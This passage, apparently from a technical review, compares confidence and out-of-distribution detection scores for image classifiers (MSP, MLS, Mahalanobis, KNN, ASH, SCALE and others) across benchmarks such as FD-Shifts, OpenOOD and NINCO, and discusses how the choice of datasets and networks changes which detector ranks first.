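Jaeger and colleagues ran a broader test, called FD-Shifts, in 2022. They trained classifiers on six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), iWildCam (animal photographs from camera traps), CAMELYON17 (tissue images from several hospitals) and BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes). They tested the classifiers on ordinary test images, new classes and unseen varieties of known classes. For the two CIFAR sets, they also tested 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths.

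MLS was one of the methods compared with MSP. Several others came from research on uncertainty and misclassification, including the entropy of the probabilities and three methods that train the network to estimate its own confidence: ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and one by DeVries and Taylor. Jaeger and colleagues also averaged some scores over 50 predictions with Monte Carlo dropout. They used small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and tested the Mahalanobis score only on the transformer.

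The transformer's results on CIFAR-100 show the general pattern. The values are AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better:

| Test images | MSP | MLS | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| New classes from SVHN | 456 | 452 | 470 |

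MSP led only when the images belonged to known classes. On the convolutional networks, MSP had a lower AURC than MLS in ten of the 12 tests without new classes and tied in the other two. Both ties were on CAMELYON17, where the classifier only has to tell tumour from normal tissue. With two classes, the logits tend to be roughly equal and opposite, so the largest logit, which MLS uses, and the gap between the logits, which determines MSP, give nearly the same ranking.

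However, MLS won eight of the 11 new-class tests on the convolutional networks. Each score won two of the four tests in which the new classes resembled the known ones, but MLS won six of the seven in which the images looked very different. Jaeger and colleagues had removed the misclassified ID images from all of these tests, so MLS did not gain from accepting the classifier's mistakes. It evidently has some real advantage on images that look nothing like the training data.

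The main conclusion of FD-Shifts is that a simple softmax baseline performed best overall. Either plain MSP or MSP averaged over Monte Carlo dropout was the best score, or close to it, on every ordinary test set and every shift except new classes. Which of the two was better varied, so choosing one in advance would not always have given the better result. On ordinary camera-trap images with the convolutional network, dropout averaging improved the AURC from 62.3 to 52.6. On tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals with the transformer, it worsened the AURC from 62.5 to 304.

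Some specialised methods also won individual tests, but none beat the softmax scores across the whole range of tests. With the convolutional network on ordinary CAMELYON17 images, ConfidNet had an AURC of 5.04, half that of plain MSP. But it did worse on ordinary camera-trap images, with an AURC of 143 against MSP's 62.3.

Rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round values very close to 1 to exactly 1. This happens to MSP once the top logit leads the others by more than about 17, so images with leads of 18 and 25 tie, although the second prediction is more certain. Accurate transformers often produce leads this large. On CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found rounding errors in 82% of the transformer's predictions. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised MSP's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 85.9% to 94.9% without changing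 the classifier.

They used 64-bit numbers for their main results and recommend either doing the same or applying a temperature before softmax. Using 64-bit numbers is better for a comparison, since temperature can also change the ranking for reasons unrelated to precision. Published MSP results on transformers may be too low if the researchers used 32-bit probabilities.

### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, CT slices of organs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. They looked only at mistakes on images from the intended domain, because they reasoned that most images a hospital system receives will be of this kind.

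None of the other scores consistently beat softmax confidence. They included Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet, network ensembles and TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. TrustScore did well on some datasets but did clearly worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes less cleanly. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the test with two other architectures, leaving out three methods that needed separate training, and again found that no score reliably beat softmax.

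The colon tissue dataset includes some covariate shift, because its training and test images came from different clinical centres. The X-ray and retina datasets have only two classes each, and for these Bernhardt and colleagues set the classifier's decision threshold to give 20% false positives on validation data. The predicted class could then have a probability below 0.5, and they used that probability as the confidence, so the baseline on these two datasets was not always the maximum probability.

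Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC rather than risk-coverage curves because the curves depend on the classifier's accuracy as well as the quality of the score. An ensemble that makes fewer mistakes gets a better curve even if its score is no better at detecting the remaining ones. Ensembles raised accuracy (from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells) but did not consistently improve the ranking of errors. Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, because it includes accuracy. AUROC is better for judging a score, while AURC is better for choosing a complete system. Despite preferring different measures, the two groups reached similar conclusions about softmax.

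A score that ranks well against the alternatives may still be too weak for clinical use. Softmax confidence had an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, well above chance. But when Bernhardt and colleagues allowed the detector to reject 20% of the correct predictions, it still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

### The 2026 comparison

The studies from 2022 and 2023 left out many post-hoc scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier filled part of this gap in February 2026 by following the FD-Shifts procedure with about 20 scores, including energy, GradNorm, Mahalanobis, ViM, NNGuide and fDBD. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, and fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

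They ranked the scores in each test and used statistical tests to find the top group, meaning the scores whose ranks did not differ significantly from the best. On ID mistakes, MSP and GEN, a form of entropy computed from the largest probabilities, dominated the top groups for both networks. The other scores in the transformer's top groups were also computed from the probabilities. The success of several different summaries of the probabilities supports the explanation based on competition between classes better than a win for MSP alone would.

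The exact boundaries of the top groups are less certain. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier treated AURC and AUGRC results as separate observations, although both come from the same ranking of the same images. This can make differences look more certain than they are. The images were small, so the study does not replace a test on ImageNet-1K. Under larger shifts, other scores ranked highest, and which ones did depended on the network.

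### How counting mistakes as familiar reverses the ranking

The same property that helps MSP find mistakes can hurt it when the task is to find new classes. Krumpl and colleagues measured this by splitting the ID images according to whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. They report these AUROCs, in per cent, averaged over their ResNet-50 models:

| Comparison | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
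| Correctly labelled ID images above new classes | 90.72 | 89.13 | 89.67 |
| Mislabelled ID images above new classes | 67.70 | 83.96 | 89.66 |
| Correctly labelled ID images above mislabelled ones | 84.75 | 63.15 | 50.03 |

MSP is slightly better than the other two at separating new classes from correctly labelled images, but far worse at separating them from mislabelled images, because it gives many mislabelled images scores as low as those of new classes.

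The usual new-class test mixes the two groups. A randomly chosen ID image has a correct label with probability *a*, the classifier's accuracy, so for one classifier and one test set

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(mislabelled)

The baseline ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.19%. Using that value gives

MSP: 0.7619 × 90.72 + 0.2381 × 67.70 ≈ 85.2

KNN: 0.7619 × 89.13 + 0.2381 × 83.96 ≈ 87.9

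Counting ID mistakes as inputs to accept therefore puts KNN almost three points ahead, although MSP is better on the images that the classifier gets right. These totals are approximate because they combine averages over many models with the accuracy of one model. The KNN total is very close to the overall figure of 87.93 that Krumpl and colleagues report.

If the AUROCs in the table stayed the same, MSP would overtake KNN once accuracy reached about 91%, because fewer ID images would be mistakes. But a more accurate network would also change the AUROCs. The reversal doesn't happen on every test set. In OpenOOD's 2023 near-OOD results for ResNet-50, MSP was ahead of KNN even when mistakes were counted as inputs to accept. The averages of Krumpl and colleagues also include images very different from the training data, such as handwritten digits.

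Suppose the detector should accept only correctly classified ID images, and that half of the images it should reject are misclassified ID images and half come from new classes. The AUROC is then the average of the first and third rows of the table, which is about 87.7 for MSP, 76.1 for KNN and 69.9 for GRAM. MSP leads in both rows, so it would lead for any other mix of the two.

GRAM gives nearly identical results on correct and mislabelled images, which Krumpl and colleagues regard as a sign of robustness. That is true for finding new classes, but an AUROC of 50.03% means that GRAM is no better than chance at telling the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers.

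### Is MSP the strongest score overall?

The claim has good support for ID mistakes, but each comparison had gaps. The table lists which of the scores from the earlier sections competed with MSP and which of the main ones were missing:

| Study | Compared with MSP | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Averly and Chao | MLS, energy, GradNorm, ViM | Mahalanobis, KNN, GRAM, ReAct, ASH, SCALE |
| Jaeger and colleagues | MLS, Mahalanobis on the transformer | Energy, GradNorm, ViM, KNN, GRAM, ReAct, ASH, SCALE |
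| Bernhardt and colleagues | None | All of them |
| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | MLS, energy, GradNorm, Mahalanobis, ViM, NNGuide, fDBD | KNN, GRAM, ReAct, ASH, SCALE |

Krumpl and colleagues tested KNN and GRAM, and both were much worse than MSP at detecting mistakes. None of the four comparisons includes ReAct, ASH or SCALE. These methods change the features and then usually compute an energy score. The energy score did worse than MSP on mistakes in Averly and Chao's experiment, but changing the features first could alter that result. The medical study shows that MSP is competitive with methods designed to estimate uncertainty, but it doesn't compare MSP with the usual OOD scores.

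Counting ID mistakes among the images to be rejected also favours MSP, by an amount that depends on how common those mistakes are. Suppose another detector has an AUROC of 95% for new classes but only 60% for ID mistakes, while MSP has the averages from Krumpl and colleagues, 90.72% and 84.75%. MSP then has the higher combined AUROC if mistakes make up more than about 15% of the images to be rejected.

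With 10,000 ID images and an accuracy of 76.19%, the classifier makes 2,381 mistakes, and the test would have to include about 13,800 new-class images for the rival score to outperform MSP. At 99% accuracy, the classifier makes 100 mistakes, and about 580 new-class images would be enough. MSP is therefore the safer choice when the classifier is often wrong and new-class images are rare, but another score may work better for a very accurate classifier that encounters many of them.

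## Choosing the test datasets: new classes, changed appearance and mislabelled images

A detector that easily separates handwritten digits from animal photographs may still fail to flag an okapi as new, so its rank depends on which new classes it is tested on. Faults in the test sets also affect its rank. Some sets contain images of known classes labelled as new, and many differ from the training images in appearance as well as in class.

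### Sixteen pairs and no consistent winner

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, questioned the practice of proposing a detector and showing that it wins on a few chosen datasets. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). For new classes, they tested each network on the other two sets plus CelebA (faces), STL-10 (objects), Tiny ImageNet and LSUN (scenes). They did not pair CIFAR-10 with STL-10, because the two share nine of their ten classes, or CIFAR-100 with CelebA, because CIFAR-100 includes people. This left 16 pairs of training and new-class sets.

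None of the detectors saw OOD images beforehand. ODIN therefore ran at a fixed temperature of 1,000 without altering the image, and Mahalanobis used only the penultimate features. Mahalanobis had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs and beat ODIN on 12, while ODIN beat MSP on 14. Five of the pairs show how the order changed (AUROC, in per cent):

| Training set | New-class set | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
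|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 74.3 | 67.6 | 76.0 |

Mahalanobis did worse than MSP only when the CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on other small photographs of objects. With the same classifier, it scored 7.4 points higher than MSP on house numbers. Similarity to the training images doesn't fully explain this, because Mahalanobis also beat MSP when a CIFAR-10 classifier was tested on CIFAR-100 images as the new classes.

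Tajwar and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is inherently better than the others. Judging by their win counts, Mahalanobis was usually better, but the counts are a weak basis for a ranking. Six of its 14 wins over MSP came from the SVHN classifier, each by at most 1.2 points.

Six of the 16 pairs also used shrunken versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. Zhang and colleagues later left these versions out of OpenOOD because resizing had introduced artefacts that make detection trivial. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on all six of these pairs, but on only six of the other ten.

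Two artificial two-dimensional datasets show why neither kind of score can be best on every dataset. In one, the known classes form clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the new class lies around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier puts its boundary between the known clusters. The new points lie further from this boundary than any known point, so they get the highest MSP, and its AUROC is 0%. The distance to the nearest training point separates the new points from the known ones perfectly.

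In the other dataset, the new points lie near the boundary, close to a few stray training points. MSP has an AUROC of 100% there, while the nearest-point distance has only 32.5%. Averaging the distance over all the training points of a class raises its AUROC to 100%, so the second example shows a weakness of nearest-point distances, not of distance scores in general.

The size of the training set also mattered. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on 10% of the images, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on three pairs instead of 12. They attribute this to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from little data.

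### Near and far results in OpenOOD

The 2023 version of OpenOOD tests many more scores on larger problems. These are its AUROCs, in per cent, for seven post-hoc scores on near-OOD and far-OOD images:

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| MLS | 87.5 | 91.1 | 81.1 | – | 76.5 | 89.6 |
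| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 | 57.6 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 73.0 | 90.3 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | about 80.8 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | about 78.2 | 80.6 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

The table omits MLS's far-OOD result on CIFAR-100. In the other five columns, MLS is within 0.6 points of energy. The two approximate values are derived from averages for the same networks in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026).

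ViM has the clearest reversal when only the test images change and the classifier and detector stay the same. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, it trails MSP by 5.3 points on near-OOD images but leads it by 3.9 on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, it ranks last of the seven detectors on near-OOD images and third on far-OOD images.

ASH's rank differs between training sets. It leads on ImageNet-1K but trails MSP by more than 12 points on CIFAR-10, on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The networks also differ, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, but this cannot explain the whole gap on CIFAR-10. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 200 of the ImageNet classes, ASH trailed MSP by only about one point on near-OOD images (82.4% against 83.3%) and led by almost four on far-OOD images (93.9% against 90.1%).

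Far-OOD datasets can be harder to detect than near-OOD ones. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, MSP does worse on digits, house numbers, textures and scenes than on the two near-OOD sets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

OpenOOD has separate public leaderboards for each training set, so a reader has to choose one before looking up a winner. The 2026 results of Guglielmo and Masana confirm that the choice still matters. They tuned each method and averaged its AUROC over all the near- and far-OOD sets:

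| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.0 | 80.2 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| ReAct | 89.3 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| ASH-S | 82.9 | 81.5 | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| SCALE | 85.2 | 81.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RAS | 90.2 | 82.1 | 89.5 | 86.6 |

RAS, their own method, sorts an image's activations by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank among training images. It is the best of the five on the two CIFAR sets, but SCALE beats it by almost four points on ImageNet-1K.

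Guglielmo and Masana also tested SCALE's assumption that ID activations have a higher mean relative to their spread than OOD activations. It was false in three of these four set-ups. When it is false, the theory predicts that pruning should help and scaling should hurt, so the best treatment depends on the pair of datasets. But this prediction is not reliable. ASH-S, which prunes, beats SCALE in only two of the four set-ups, so SCALE must win in at least one where the assumption is false.

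### What the extra datasets do to an average

New-class benchmarks usually average results across datasets, so adding easy datasets can change which detector ranks first. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-50 on OpenOOD's five new-class sets for ImageNet-1K and three more: the digits of MNIST, the small clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, and a set of COVID images. Their own detector, SAID, re-encodes the activations of several layers so that only a few units are active, then compares the result with the average for the predicted class.

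Grouping their AUROCs gives these averages:

| Score | Two near-OOD sets | Three far-OOD sets | Three extra sets | OpenOOD's five | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 76.5 | 89.6 | 91.9 | 84.3 | 87.2 |
| KNN | 66.1 | 89.7 | 98.8 | 80.3 | 87.2 |
| ViM | 72.0 | 91.9 | 98.4 | 83.9 | 89.3 |
| SAID | 71.4 | 92.4 | 99.0 | 84.0 | 89.6 |

MLS and KNN have the same average over all eight sets, although MLS is ten points better on near-OOD images. KNN has the higher AUROC on MNIST (99.9% against 96.1%), but MLS has the higher one on SSB-hard, the larger near-OOD set (72.5% against 56.4%). MLS is therefore the better choice for detecting new classes that resemble the training classes, such as okapis, and KNN for detecting digits among photographs.

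SAID has the highest average of the eight detectors in the comparison, but MLS is first on OpenOOD's five sets alone, so SAID's lead on this network depends on the three extra sets. On a vision transformer, its lead holds on the five sets alone, with 88.9% against 87.5% for the runner-up.

Detector rankings also vary between datasets within the far-OOD group. KNN beats MLS by nine points on textures (97.4% against 88.4%) but loses by almost five on the plant photographs of iNaturalist (86.5% against 91.2%). A benchmark with two texture sets and no plants would favour KNN, even if all its images were far-OOD.

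### Known classes marked as new

An image in a "new-class" test set may also contain a known object, such as a zebra in the background. A detector that accepts the image is right, but the test counts an error. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, addressed this problem for ImageNet-1K by making cleaned subsets of existing test sets and building a new test set, NINCO. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO covers 64 classes, and its makers inspected each image to confirm that it contained no known object.

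Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many detectors work better than previously thought, once images of known classes are no longer counted as misses. But most detectors did not work reliably with every classifier. Many combinations of detector and classifier failed even basic checks, which the researchers call OOD unit tests.

If a share *c* of the supposedly new images actually shows known classes, the measured AUROC is

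AUROC = (1 − c) × AUROC(new classes) + c × AUROC(known classes marked as new)

A detector that scores the wrongly marked images like ordinary ID images has an AUROC of 50% on them. Suppose *c* is 20% and the detector's AUROC on real new classes is 95%. The measured AUROC is then 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%. The effect on FPR95 is larger. The detector accepts about 95% of the wrongly marked images, so a true FPR95 of 10% becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 95 = 27%. Even a detector that is perfect on the real new classes would have a measured FPR95 of 19%.

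If every detector scored these images like ordinary ID images, the order by AUROC would stay the same and only the gaps would shrink. The order can change when detectors differ in how they score them. The mislabelled images are probably often unusual, with a small zebra at the edge or several objects in view, and a score such as MSP may fall when two objects from known classes split the probability.

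Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 92% on new classes and 50% on images of known classes mislabelled as new, while detector B has 90% and 70%. If 20% of the images marked as new are mislabelled, A scores 83.6% overall and B scores 86%. B scores higher because it rejects more of the mislabelled images. Removing them from the test set would put A ahead.

Contamination also occurs outside ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues excluded 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene dataset Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Tajwar and colleagues knew that some Tiny ImageNet classes were similar to CIFAR classes, but they kept it as a new-class set for both CIFAR classifiers because earlier papers had used the same dataset pairs.

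The way researchers select test images can favour some detectors over others, even if every image belongs to a new class. ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 with MSP mistook for known classes, which puts MSP at a disadvantage. OpenOOD leaves out ImageNet-O for this reason.

Zhang and colleagues raise a related objection to a 2023 benchmark by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, which sorts new-class images into difficulty levels using the scores of the detector under test. Each detector then gets a different set of "hard" images, so the results show that detector's weaknesses but are difficult to compare across detectors.

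### New classes that also look different

Imagine a detector that reacts only to style. It gives every photograph a high score and every sketch a low one, and cannot tell a zebra from an okapi. Its AUROC depends entirely on which images the test includes:

| Images to accept | Images to reject | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra photographs | Okapi sketches | 100% |
| Zebra photographs | Okapi photographs | 50% |
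| Zebra sketches | Okapi sketches | 50% |
| Zebra sketches | Okapi photographs | 0% |

This detector would look useful only on a test like the one in the first row, but many popular test sets are of that kind. For example, house numbers and textures differ from a CIFAR classifier's training images in both class and appearance.

Taking the new classes from the same source as the known ones can reduce the difference in appearance. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the Tiny Images collection, so their photographs look much alike. OpenOOD includes at least one set of this kind in each near-OOD group. For ImageNet-1K, that set is SSB-hard, whose classes come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

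Researchers can also divide a single dataset, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other four as new. This keeps appearance similar across the known and new classes, but Zhang and colleagues consider the resulting classification tasks too small to represent real use.

Tajwar and colleagues describe an experiment from *Generalized ODIN* that tested the two shifts separately. It used DomainNet, which has the same classes in several styles, to build one test with new classes and another with known classes in a new style. Mahalanobis did worse than MSP in most of these tests and succeeded mainly at detecting random noise.

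For ImageNet-1K, Yang and colleagues built *ImageNet-OOD* to test semantic shift and as little else as possible. They selected 31,807 images by hand from 637 new classes, which come from the same hierarchy of concepts as ImageNet's classes. As described earlier, most of MLS's apparent advantage over MSP on this dataset came from giving higher scores to misclassified ID images.

OpenOOD's results also fit the idea that appearance accounts for much of the gain over MSP. On ImageNet-1K's far-OOD images, all six other scores in the earlier table beat MSP, and ASH beats it by 10.5 points. On near-OOD images, only MLS, ReAct and ASH beat it, by at most 2.2 points.

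This comparison cannot isolate the effect of appearance, because Zhang and colleagues put the ImageNet sets that detectors performed poorly on into the near-OOD group. Gains may be smaller there simply because the images are hard. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that most developers designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data, which would favour gains there. Gains on new classes are still possible, as SCALE's near-OOD AUROC of 81.4% is more than five points above MSP's.

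### Accepting a change of appearance

In full-spectrum evaluation, a detector should accept images of known classes even when their appearance changes. For the ImageNet-1K version, Zhang and colleagues added three sets to the ordinary ID images: the renditions of ImageNet-R, the newer photographs of ImageNetV2, and 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over 15 corruption types at five strengths.

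The new-class images stayed the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the added images. For most detectors, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points. The table compares MSP and GradNorm with SHE, which measures how far an image's features lie from a stored template for each class.

| Score | Near, ordinary test | Near, full-spectrum | Far, ordinary test | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
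| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

MSP loses the most in both groups and falls from first to last on near-OOD images. This is partly because the classifier's accuracy drops from 76.2% on the ordinary images to 54.4% on the combined set, so it mislabels almost half of the images that the detector should accept. MSP tends to give mislabelled images low scores, which is reasonable, but full-spectrum evaluation counts this as a fault.

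The combined AUROC is an average of the results on ordinary and shifted images, weighted by how many of each the test contains. If the test had equal numbers of each, MSP's near-OOD AUROC on the shifted images alone would be 2 × 60.8 − 76.0 = 45.6%, and GradNorm's would be 52.4%. Both are close to chance, so a zebra sketch would score above an okapi photograph about as often as below it. GradNorm's lead over MSP in this test therefore does not make it a good full-spectrum detector.

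Changing how the classifier is trained can help somewhat. AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image with the original, raised the near-OOD full-spectrum AUROC to 69.7% for SHE and 67.1% for GradNorm, but only to 63.1% for MSP. MOS, which trains the classifier with groups of related classes, had the smallest drop between the two tests, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from such augmentation on far-OOD images.

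### Detecting a change of appearance

Other researchers instead reward detectors for rejecting known classes whose appearance has changed. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran what they call the first comprehensive benchmark of OpenOOD's post-hoc detectors on such changes, known as covariate shift. They used OpenOOD's datasets and BROAD, which includes both new classes and covariate shift.

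Mondal and colleagues compared 21 methods, and only their own ranked in the top three on every combination of dataset and architecture. It applies a piecewise linear function to each activation. Because they both developed the method and ran the comparison, independent tests would be useful. Their result also confirms that the existing detectors are inconsistent here, as they are on new classes.

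Small changes are the hardest to detect. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) built ImageNet tests with "near" and "far" covariate shift from newly collected photographs, corruptions, renditions and AI-generated images. They report that standard OOD detectors are ineffective when the shift affects the whole image.

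They explain the difficulty using the total variation distance, *TV*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. If ordinary and shifted images are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

lowest error = (1 − TV)/2

The best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time when *TV* is 0.9, and 45% of the time, hardly better than guessing, when *TV* is 0.1. This distance also limits AUROC. At any threshold, the share of ordinary images a detector accepts is at most *TV* higher than the share of shifted images it accepts, so AUROC is at most 1/2 + *TV* − *TV*²/2, or 59.5% for a *TV* of 0.1.

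Poor detection of a small shift does not prove that the distributions overlap heavily. Gabetni and colleagues assume heavy overlap, but they also report that their own method, which learns from ID images and an unlabelled mixture of ID and shifted images, comes close to a detector trained with full labels. If that detector does well, the images contain evidence of the shift that standard scores do not use.

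The choice of layer is a likely reason. When Karmacharya and colleagues plotted a vision transformer's re-encoded activations, corrupted images largely overlapped with ordinary images in the final layer but were easier to separate in earlier layers, especially 4 and 7. ImageNet-C and textures were most distinct in earlier layers, and NINCO and ImageNet-R in the final layer. Gabetni and colleagues also take features from the middle of the network, at the sixth block of a transformer.

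This makes sense because a classifier has to recognise a slightly blurred zebra as a zebra, so it can discard the blur before the last layer. A score computed from that layer may then have little left to detect. Even large changes can go undetected, as most of the ImageNet-R renditions did in Averly and Chao's test of MSP.

Missing a small shift may be harmless if the classifier still labels the image correctly. An engineer checking whether a camera has become dirty still needs to detect the shift, but can use a whole batch of images to do so. Gabetni and colleagues' method requires such a batch of unlabelled images, so it solves an easier problem than scoring each image alone.

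The choice of software can also determine which behaviour a benchmark rewards. Zhang and colleagues point out that PyTorch-OOD, another library for comparing detectors, treated images from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as OOD, while OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests treat them as ID. Separating ordinary zebra images from zebra sketches therefore improves a score's results in PyTorch-OOD but worsens them in OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests.

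### Checks for a list of test datasets

These checks need only the images, the scores and the classifier's predictions:

1. Compare the class names of the training and test sets, then look at the 100 "new-class" images with the highest scores. Photographs of known classes are likely to collect there. Use more than one detector to find them, since each may miss different ones, and remove the same images for every detector.
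2. Give some ID images the same resizing, cropping and compression as the new-class images. If their scores fall, the detector is reacting to the processing. This would have exposed the problem with the shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet pictures.
3. Look for at least one new-class set that resembles the training data in source and style. SSB-hard, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are candidates for ImageNet-1K. With only digits and textures, a test cannot show whether a detector recognises new objects.
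4. Find out how the images were chosen. A set selected to fool MSP on a ResNet-50 should not count as evidence against MSP.
5. Report known classes with changed appearance separately, along with the classifier's accuracy on them and whether the detector was supposed to accept or reject them. For corruptions, give each strength its own result, because an average can combine mild blur that every detector misses with heavy noise that every detector catches.
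6. Calculate the new-class AUROC again using only the ID images that the classifier labels correctly. If a detector's lead disappears, it came from accepting the classifier's mistakes.
7. Leave out one dataset at a time and recalculate the average. Then do the same for whole groups, such as all the digit and clothing sets. A winner that changes, as it did when the three extra sets were removed from Karmacharya and colleagues' comparison, is a reason to report the groups separately.
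8. Compare the gaps with the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10's far-OOD images, MLS leads MSP by 0.4 points, but its standard deviation over three runs is 0.9. ASH's deficit of 12 points is much larger than its standard deviation of 2.6.

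## Choosing the models: architecture and training change the winner

Two ResNet-50 networks trained on the same photographs can produce different features and logits if their training recipes differ. Every post-hoc score uses these features and logits, so a detector can win on one network and do poorly on the other.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues measured this effect on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K. The baseline uses the original training recipe. Fifteen networks used adversarial training, which means they learned from images with small pixel changes designed to mislead them, and 22 learned from images altered or mixed in various ways. Seven first learned features by comparing images with one another. Ten use newer recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy, and the last keeps its spatial filters random.

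Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on each network, using eight sets of new-class images from the four categories described earlier (near-OOD, far-OOD, extreme and synthetic). Nobody had optimised these networks for OOD detection. They also retuned the adjustable detectors for each network, because the published settings usually come from networks with ordinary training and could have favoured the baseline.

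The study includes only one network for almost every training recipe, so it cannot separate the effect of a recipe from chance variation between training runs. One comparison suggests that this variation is small. The adversarial group includes a network trained with the strength of the pixel changes set to zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Krumpl and colleagues report an average AUROC of 88.90% for this network across all detectors and datasets, compared with 89.07% for the baseline.

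### How much depends on the pairing

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. Some of these sources are interactions, which are effects of combining factors. Suppose detector A scores 90% on network 1 and 80% on network 2, while detector B scores 80% and 90%. Each detector and each network averages 85%, so all the variation comes from the pairing. If B had scored 80% and 70% instead, there would be no interaction, because A would lead by ten points on both networks.

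| Source of variation in AUROC | Share |
|---|---|
| Dataset category | 34.22% |
| Network and detector in combination | 21.05% |
| Network | 9.69% |
| Network, detector and category in combination | 8.66% |
| Detector | 7.08% |
| Detector and category in combination | 5.30% |
| Network and category in combination | 3.39% |
| Remainder | 10.62% |

The dataset category has the largest share, but it alone cannot change which detector wins, because it reflects how much harder some categories are than others for the average detector. A ranking depends on the four terms that involve the detector, which add up to 42.09%. Half of that comes from the combination of network and detector, and only about a sixth from the detector alone, meaning differences that hold across networks and categories.

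Some of this is noise, because a term with thousands of possible combinations absorbs variation by chance. Judging by the remaining variation, which comes from differences between test sets in the same category, chance would produce about 2.5 of the 21.05 points for the pairing of network and detector, but about 7.5 of the 8.66 points for all three in combination. Krumpl and colleagues call the three-way effect systematic, but chance could account for most of it. The pairing of network and detector is still more than two and a half times as important as the detector alone.

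Leaving out the near-OOD sets raised this pairing's share of the total variation to about a third. All detectors struggle on near-OOD images, and the resulting gap between categories accounts for much of the variation when those images are included. Removing them makes the total smaller, so the differences between pairings make up a larger share of it.

### SCALE's lead and the detectors behind it

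For each network, Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors by average AUROC, then averaged the ranks over the 56 networks. SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.15. A detector that came first on every network would have a mean rank of 1, and one ranked at random would average 11. SCALE was therefore usually near the top, but other detectors often beat it.

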